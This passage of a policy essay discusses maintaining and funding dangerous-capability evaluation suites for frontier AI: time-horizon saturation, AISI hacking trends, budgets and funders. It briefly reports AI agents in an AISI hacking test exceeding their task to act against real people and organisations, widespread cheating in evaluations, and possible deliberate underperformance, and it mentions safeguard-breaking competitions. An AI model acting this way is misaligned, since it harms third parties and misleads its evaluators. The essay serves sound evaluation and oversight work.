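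The improvement lasted three weeks, until METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. Its horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate, worse than before the update. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra called the benchmark "nearly saturated", as did METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

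The interval widened because the horizon is the point where a fitted success curve falls to 50%, and testers see too few failures to locate that point when a model solves most of the longest tasks. The interval's upper limit is then almost unbounded. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

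The replacement came six months later, on 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues published the update that also included METR's test of AI-designed evaluations. According to Newsroom America, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

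Doubling times can be compared only if they cover the same period and use the same version. Time Horizon 1.1 gave a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months), but 89 days (2.9 months) for models from 2024 onward. Comparing 3.6 months with the first figure would suggest that progress has sped up, while comparing it with the second would suggest a slowdown.

The longer tasks may also measure something different. Cotra argues that work taking a month or more usually splits into pieces that several people can do in parallel, so the hours one person would need become a poor measure of difficulty. Fithian points out that the roughly straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time in the current tasks may not hold for longer ones. A maintainer would want several models with usable scores on both sets of tasks before joining the November results to the old trend line.

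### Which quantity to keep continuous

Outside reanalyses of METR's data suggest that the pace of progress is more certain than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for ordinary uncertainty in those times widened the models' intervals by 14%.

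If every human completion time is twice as long as it should be, every time horizon doubles too, and the trend on a logarithmic scale moves up without changing its slope. But an error that grows with task length changes the slope. For example, METR may have had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and progress look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

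Fithian and Nguyen refitted the series with item response theory and allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with human time. Their horizons predicted held-out results better than METR's, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. They did not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published series almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore track models' ability more accurately than it tracks their horizons in hours.

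Changing the required reliability does not provide an independent check. METR calculates every horizon from the same two fitted numbers, the 50% horizon *h* and the steepness *β* of the model's success curve:

horizon at reliability *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

*Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) warns that getting better at long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. If a model's 50% horizon, *h*, is 60 minutes and the slope of its success curve, *β*, is 1, its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Suppose the next model does better on long tasks, so that *h* rises to 90 minutes but the curve flattens to a *β* of 0.7. Its 80% horizon falls to about 12 minutes, even if it does just as well on short tasks as the first model.

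A suite should not promise that time horizons in hours will stay comparable across versions, because individual horizons moved by as much as 57% between METR's versions. The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times, but a change in the mix of tasks still moved it by 21%. The order of the models was the most stable. All seven models with estimates from both versions in METR's comparison kept their places.

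A maintainer can safely promise continuity across versions only for each model's ability relative to a few named reference models, measured under frozen conditions. Readers can use these relative measurements to tell which model is stronger and roughly how many months one developer is behind another. The maintainer can still publish hours and doubling times if each is labelled with its version and starting date.

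Forecasts need even more caution. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four statistical models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

This is awkward for safety frameworks because their thresholds are set as levels. If a company's threshold is "a horizon of eight hours" and a new version raises every estimate by 50%, a model could cross the threshold without being any more capable. A company should tie each threshold to a numbered version and convert it to the next version before testing new models, so that nobody can choose a conversion to get the result they want.

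### A change in AI or a change in the test?

AISI's hacking series shows how hard it is to separate the two from the headline figures alone. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. AISI describes the difference as an acceleration.

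At least part of it may have another explanation. If the November estimate also started in late 2024, the horizon had doubled about 1.6 times by November. At one doubling every 4.7 months, it would have doubled about 3.4 times by February. That would require nearly two doublings in three months, much faster than either estimate. If the November estimate started earlier, the two figures describe different periods, and we can learn little from comparing them about what changed that winter.

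AISI could settle this by repeating the February calculation with only the models it had in November. If the result is still about 8 months, the newer models caused the change. If it is close to 4.7 months, the starting date, the tasks or some other part of the method caused it.

AISI checked whether the later figure, 4.7 months, depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results for about the same period. The 4.7 months is therefore a credible estimate of the pace since late 2024, but the fall from 8 months is weak evidence that the pace nearly doubled.

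Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the February trend predicted, and AISI does not know whether they mark a new trend. Its suite can barely measure how far ahead they are, because only six tasks take eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. Even with the token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. A lower cap would make the models fail more often, but it would start a different series that measured how well models work on a small budget.

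### When to retire a test, and what it is still good for

A maintainer should retire a test from use on leading models once an audit has established the highest achievable score, the top models tie at that score, and the test cannot distinguish two models that other tests have distinguished. For a time-horizon suite, a simpler trigger is an upper confidence limit more than four times the estimate. That rule would have flagged the first version of METR's suite when Opus 4.5 was tested and the second when Opus 4.6 was tested.

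Maintainers can retire part of a test's range and keep the rest in use. METR did this with its notice about measurements above 16 hours. A two-hour horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 is still as informative as it was before Mythos Preview came out.

If the answers are wrong or the test never measured the intended skill, the maintainer should withdraw the scores for every model. If the items have leaked, the test is still valid for models trained before the leak.

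A saturated test is most useful for open-weight and smaller models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60% on Cybench, so a downloadable model of about that strength would score in the test's most informative range. Open-weight scores matter for safety because a developer cannot reliably keep safeguards on a model once people can download it. An old hacking test can show roughly when anyone with enough computing power could get a model with a skill that only a few companies' models once had. The maintainer should keep private items private after retirement, or developers may train future open-weight models on them.

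Retired tests can also detect regressions. If a leading model solved all 40 tasks and its successor fails six, the drop is unlikely to be chance. The testing software may have broken, or the new model may be refusing more often or deliberately underperforming. Any of these would also distort its scores on harder tests, where a drop is less obvious. This check needs only one attempt per task, so it costs little to run on every new model.

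A score on a retired test needs a label attached, because people will otherwise quote the number alone. A label might read: "Hacking suite 2.1.4, 39 of 40 tasks (ceiling 40), one attempt, 2.5 million tokens, safeguards off, run on 3 March 2027. Retired for leading models in January 2027. High scores are a lower bound on ability." The same kind of label also works for a small model that scores 30%, because that score is well below the ceiling and still measures what the model can do under those conditions.

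## Who would pay for and run a standing suite

Most of the cost of a standing suite is the time of the skilled people needed to retest old models, audit items and start replacements months ahead. In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, estimated that human baselines for a new set of 50 long tasks would easily cost more than $1 million. The estimate assumes that each task takes a specialist 32 hours and that two people attempt each one, for a total of 3,200 hours. Many academics were shocked that the whole of GPQA, a science benchmark from 2023, cost about $100,000.

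The estimate works out to about $310 an hour, or $20,000 a task, not including the cost of writing the tasks. It is a rough figure for tasks like METR's, which mostly involve software. Virologists and professional hackers may charge more or less.

### A yearly budget

Most published costs for hazard tests are for running the models. AISI's average attempt at a hacking task cost about $10, some of Irregular's harder challenges cost nearly $100, and GPT-6 Astra's median solve of the Zero Energy range cost $429. The best public figure for building a test is the time Zero Energy took, which was five months.

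The table uses these figures to estimate the yearly cost of a modest suite with 50 long hacking tasks, 300 questions on virology and laboratory protocols, and a series of cyber ranges. It assumes the maintainer replaces all the tasks and questions every year, pays outside specialists $312.50 an hour (the METR researcher's implied rate), and spends $300,000 a year on each employee, including overheads.

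| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines for the long tasks | 50 tasks × 2 people × 32 hours | $1.00 million |
| Writing and checking the long tasks | 64 hours each, twice the time to solve one | $1.00 million |
| Biology questions | 300 questions × 5 hours for writing, checks and baselines | $0.47 million |
| Cyber ranges | Two teams of four engineers | $2.40 million |
| Running the models | 20 evaluations at about $34,300 | $0.69 million |
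| Upkeep | Six people for audits, statistics, software and reports | $1.80 million |
| Live monitoring | Five people, to keep one on duty day and night | $1.50 million |
| **Total** | | **$8.86 million** |

The 20 evaluations cover 12 new models and eight older ones that the maintainer reruns to link versions of the suite. Each evaluation includes six attempts at every long task, at $100 an attempt, and ten runs on a range, at $429 a run. The budget pays for two teams to build ranges because a range that takes five months to build may stay useful for only four months. It leaves out premises, secure servers, insurance and laboratory work, and assumes that developers don't charge for access to their models.

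The staffing figures are guesses and could easily be wrong by half. Replacing the tasks and questions twice a year would add about $2.5 million. Running the models accounts for less than a tenth of the total, but that share could grow quickly because newer models make good use of much larger token budgets. If each evaluation cost ten times as much to run, the total would rise to about $15 million. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". AISI's open-source tool optstop reduces this cost by ending a test early once the results are precise enough.

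### The cost of running tests safely

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone far beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as testers often do when they want to see the most a model can do. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI resumed most of its evaluation activity around 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests.

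Real-time monitoring is expensive because a run can last more than 40 hours, as on Zero Energy, and someone has to be on duty overnight. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes 4.8 people working 35 hours each. Software can do much of the watching, but a person still has to be available to stop a run. Someone also has to read the transcripts afterwards, because AISI reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

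A pause also costs money because the maintainer must keep paying its staff, about $475,000 a month in the worked budget. If a range stays useful for four months, a two-month pause uses up half of that time. AISI could assign several of its teams to the repairs and had help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A maintainer with the budget's staff of 19 would have to take people off building the next version, so it should keep some money in reserve for outside help.

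### Developers pooling money

Developers already pay for most hazard testing, and they could share the cost through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from four companies and several philanthropists, which would cover the suite in the worked budget for a little over a year.

So far the Forum has funded specific projects. In their account of SecureBio's work in 2025, Mueller and Donoughe report several grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the same body. The grants supported research on AI agents, work on operational security, and follow-on research from earlier pilots. Mueller and Donoughe don't give the amounts or end dates, and none of the grants they describe was for maintaining an existing test.

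Companies can also build a test together without the Forum. According to Axios, Anthropic said in summer 2026 that it was creating a standard benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. The benchmark covers jailbreaks, particularly how much harm a successful one could do, so it measures a model's protections more than its capabilities.

A shared capability suite would have to serve companies that test for different capabilities. In the Frontier Model Forum's list of its members' hacking thresholds, one of Meta's is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, which a cyber range can test. Amazon's is helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them, which requires a test with human participants or at least a different set of tasks. Members also choose their evaluations partly according to their own resources.

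Developers that pay for the suite would have a conflict of interest, because high scores can oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release. They would gain from easier thresholds or from tests that suit their own models, and a member that disliked its results could stop paying. Fixing contributions for several years and giving funders no say over the test items or what the maintainer publishes would remove much of this influence, but developers would have to agree to those terms.

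### Public institutes

AISI comes closest to running a standing suite at public expense. It decides what goes into its tests, so no developer can veto a difficult one.

AISI, however, depends on developers for access to unreleased models. It has no legal power to compel companies to share them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. A suite that relies on voluntary access can therefore lose the models it most needs to test at short notice, even when developers are willing to share them.

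This dependence may also make a public institute reluctant to publish findings that embarrass a company. AISI does publish unwelcome results, such as the finding that OpenAI's models solved its hardest range, though OpenAI had itself reached a similar view of those models. AISI has no plans to become a regulator, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AISI is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

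Staffing is another constraint, since AISI pays less than private companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff and think it should not become a research funder. They would rather it set requirements for British testing firms, which the national accreditation service could then certify. Under this plan, AISI could define what a good suite looks like and private firms could maintain it.

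The American institute, CAISSI, has bought more of its tests from outside organisations. Under its earlier name, CAISI, it gave SecureBio a research contract on biology, and its partnership with Scale AI produced the DualChem questions. In May 2026 the US government also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that CAISSI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then announced a testing platform that supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas.

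In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the institute into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A law would make the institute harder for a future administration to close. But authorisation only permits spending. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill, usually one year at a time, which is a poor fit for a suite whose trend line has to run for many years.

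SecureBio has part of a contract to supply biological evaluations to the EU AI Office. The AI Act lets the Office evaluate general-purpose models in certain circumstances but doesn't require it to maintain a suite of tests.

### What came of the 1 August deadline

Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does require upkeep. It directs the US Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process for hacking ability. It also directs them to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to their models. Both were due within 60 days, by 1 August 2026 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

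A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the official's statement did not mention the benchmarking process. Some testing seems to have begun soon afterwards, since *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the NSA as taking a key role in the new programme by late August. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

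The duty covers hacking but not biology. It requires the agencies to maintain a process, which they could do while replacing every test item, and new scores would then not be comparable with old ones. The order depends on Congress providing the money, gives outsiders no right to enforce it, and lasts only as long as a president wants it to.

Secrecy limits its use as a shared standard. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry don't know which models the framework covers or what its thresholds are. Keeping a test secret makes it harder for developers to train on, but also prevents outsiders from checking its answer key, estimating its ceiling or comparing its results with their own. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reports a lawsuit against federal agencies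 over the lack of disclosure.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources briefed on White House meetings, reports that the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities. During a review of up to 30 days, the government would store each model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it, which adds to the cost of every test. Various officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. This would make a suite harder to maintain, because tedious work such as correcting an answer key needs someone responsible for it.

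The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should assess models under the order. Their agreements with sponsoring agencies restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money. They also have secure buildings and existing defence contracts, although adding an assessor would take extra time and resources. The proposal is about assessing models, but the same features would make such a centre a sensible place to keep private items for many years.

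### Philanthropy and commercial evaluators

SecureBio is a maintainer with several kinds of income. Besides the Forum's grants and the public contracts, it has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, and it sells licences for its tests to several developers. Mueller and Donoughe write that the grant allows longer-term planning and hiring. SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025.

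A foundation usually lets its grantees decide what the suite contains, and it has no model of its own to sell. But its donors may own shares in AI companies, and it may prefer results that support its view of the risks. The larger practical problem is that a foundation can change its priorities when a grant ends. A maintainer who relies on one funder needs to know at least a year ahead whether the grant will be renewed, because work on the next version has to be under way before the current one stops being useful.

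Licence fees can outlast a grant because developers keep paying for as long as they find the test useful, which gives the seller a reason to repair and renew it. But the customers are also the companies being tested, and the seller has so few possible customers that it can't afford to lose many.

SecureBio has a further conflict because it also helps developers make their models safer. It has supplied them with training data and lists of dangerous biological topics, which several used to filter what their models learned. If the lists and the tests cover the same topics, a model could score low on the tests but still know dangerous things that neither covers. A second evaluator that wrote its own test items and had no part in the filtering could check for this.

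Hacking tests have more commercial suppliers. Axios names the security company Wiz and the testing company Vals AI, alongside Irregular, as developers of new ones. SpecterOps, which helped AISI build Zero Energy, offers governments and AI companies a complete hosted service with dozens of ready-made scenarios, according to its page *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*. Renting ranges could save a small maintainer the cost of two building teams, the largest item in the worked budget.

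The seller of a hosted range controls its content, and a buyer has to be careful about exclusivity. If a developer has already practised on a ready-made scenario, an institute that rents it later will overestimate how well that developer's model would do on an unfamiliar network. SpecterOps calls its own ranges neutral and says they require long chains of reasoning that current models struggle with, but two models have since solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. A contract should therefore give the buyer the right to inspect the range, publish results, and keep an exact copy for testing later models.

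### A fee set by law

A compulsory fee would address the main weakness of voluntary funding, which is that funders can stop paying. The United States has charged drug companies fees since 1992 to help pay for reviews of their products, and Congress renews the system every five years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU charges very large online platforms a yearly fee for supervision, capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide annual net income.

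The suite in the worked budget would cost six large developers about $1.5 million a year each. A fee for each new model would be about $740,000 if 12 came out in a year, but income would fall in a year with fewer releases while most of the costs stayed the same. Small developers would also find a per-model fee hard to afford. A yearly charge based on revenue avoids both problems.

Executive Order 14409 includes no such fee and states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. A compulsory fee in the United States would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

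Fees create a conflict too, since an agency that depends on an industry's payments may want to keep that industry happy. American drug companies, for example, negotiate with their regulator over performance goals, including how quickly it reviews their products. Developers could press for faster or lighter testing. The risk is smaller if the law sets the amount in advance, guarantees the money to the maintainer whatever the results, and gives companies no role in choosing the tests. With those protections, a fee is probably the most dependable way to fund upkeep. It is also the slowest to arrange, so a suite that starts in 2027 will have to begin with grants or public money.

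### Why upkeep attracts less money

Researchers can publish a paper about a new benchmark, and its funder can announce it. They gain little from correcting five wrong answers, even if the correction changes the highest achievable score. The correction may even embarrass the maintainer, who has paid to discover that earlier scores were wrong. Private items make this problem worse, because researchers cannot publish their best items without spoiling them for future tests.

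A shared suite also benefits people who do not pay for it. If one company funds a thorough audit of the answer key, its competitors get better tests for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. A company that commissions its own private test keeps the benefit to itself.

Grant programmes also tend to fund new work. AISI's 2024 bounty asked for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities and new software for running agents. The British government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is for developing innovative technologies. AISI's Alignment Project, with £27 million from a coalition of funders, supports 60 research projects. These are reasonable uses of money, but none of them pays for maintaining an existing dangerous capability test. Institutes may still pay for upkeep from their ordinary budgets, as AISI does when its staff maintain its tests, so grant announcements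 understate total spending on upkeep.

In the worked budget, the long tasks and biology questions, with their baselines, cost about $2.5 million, or 28% of the first year's budget. A grant that covered only these, as a typical one would, would not pay for anyone to run the models, monitor the tests, repair the answer key or prepare the next version. A funder who wants a lasting suite should commit to the yearly costs before the first item exists, and pay part of the money as scheduled audits and reruns are completed.

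### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The AI security company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an example of regular reporting with 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, each on a single model. The company keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data, but it publishes dated results, a description of its methods and a log of changes. One benchmark has reached version 2.0. Readers can report errors on a dedicated page, and anyone can reuse the charts and their data.

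The reports come out quickly. The five newest are dated between 10 and 18 November 2026 and cover three models from Google DeepMind and two from OpenAI. They show that results can be published even when the test itself is private. Coverage is uneven, with 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, so readers can compare the two only on tests that were run on both.

Many of the tracker's tests measure safeguards rather than capability. The chemical and biological tests measure how often attempts to get round a model's protections succeed in getting help with weapons. On the biological test, 2.9% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. These figures do not show which model knows more about biology, because a very capable model can score well with strong safeguards and would score badly without them. The tracker therefore cannot replace a capability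 suite, especially for open models, whose safeguards users can remove.

Gray Swan renews its tests by running public competitions in which people try to break the safeguards of models whose names are hidden. The successful attacks supply material for later tests. Gray Swan has held 19 competitions since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes, or about $50,000 per competition, which is cheap compared with $1 million for baselines on 50 long tasks. A maintainer could use competitions for some hacking tasks, but open competitions are a bad way to collect biological questions because the most useful entries might contain dangerous information.

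Tests of safeguards can also saturate, in their case as failure rates approach zero. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts on the chemical test, and those of its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, failed in 2.3%. Reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 3,500 independent attempts on each model. New attacks can raise the failure rates again, which is another reason to hold the competitions.

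Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the results. On 2 December it logged a score in its change log for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name of its own line of protected models. The company publishes an independence policy, but private items make it hard for outsiders to confirm that its product faced the same test as everyone else's. An outside auditor with access to the items could check this without making them public.

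### The case against paying at all

A standing suite may not be the best use of $9 million a year, even if someone can raise it. The METR researcher who estimated the cost of baselines also forecast that, if AI keeps improving at its current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. New benchmarks keep getting more expensive, and models may saturate them before their builders finish.

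The forecast has nearly come true for hacking, since two models have solved AISI's hardest range. It is further from coming true for biology, since GPT-6 Astra stayed below all four warning marks for OpenAI's highest biological threshold. The forecast also covers only tests that exist by the end of 2026, while a living suite is meant to include newer ones. It is therefore a good argument against paying for a fixed set of items, but a weaker one against paying people to replace them.

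One alternative is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model. It measures whether the model helps someone, which is closer to the real concern than any benchmark score. But a trial takes months, and OpenAI has recently released a leading model about every two months, so its results would often describe a model that the company had already replaced. The 153-person laboratory trial, for example, tested models from mid-2025.

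Trials also take many hours of participants' time for each model. If 153 participants each spent 40 hours, one comparison would take 6,120 hours, and a new model would need new participants. The 3,200 hours of baselines in the worked budget can be used for every model tested on that version. Over 12 new models, that is about 270 hours per model.

Surveys of experts are much faster. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the maximum on Anthropic's tests for automating AI research, the company asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said it could not. Employees who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test misses, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Independent forecasters have less of a conflict of interest but may know less about the model. Survey results from different companies also aren't directly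 comparable, because the staff, work and standards differ.

The remaining option is third-party risk assessment, in which outside auditors see a company's internal information and publish a summary. Auditors can consider evidence that no benchmark contains, such as incidents, safeguards and how employees use the model. This is probably the best way to reach an overall judgement about a leading model, but it is still at an early stage, and the public has to trust auditors whose evidence it cannot see. Auditors would also want test results they can compare across companies, so third-party assessment would create demand for a suite more than it would replace one.

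The METR researcher's deeper worry is that the exercise assumes AI is not yet dangerous. Once a model has a dangerous capability, no accurate test can be reassuring. That is true, so nobody should promise that a suite will keep producing low scores. Its results would still show which models have the capability and when others gain it.

This matters most for open models. Tests that the best closed models have saturated can still measure them. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such tests can therefore give several months' warning. Because the new American framework doesn't cover open models, other testers will have to provide much of that warning. AISI and its American counterpart have already jointly tested one open model, Kimi K3, and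 found that it was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models.
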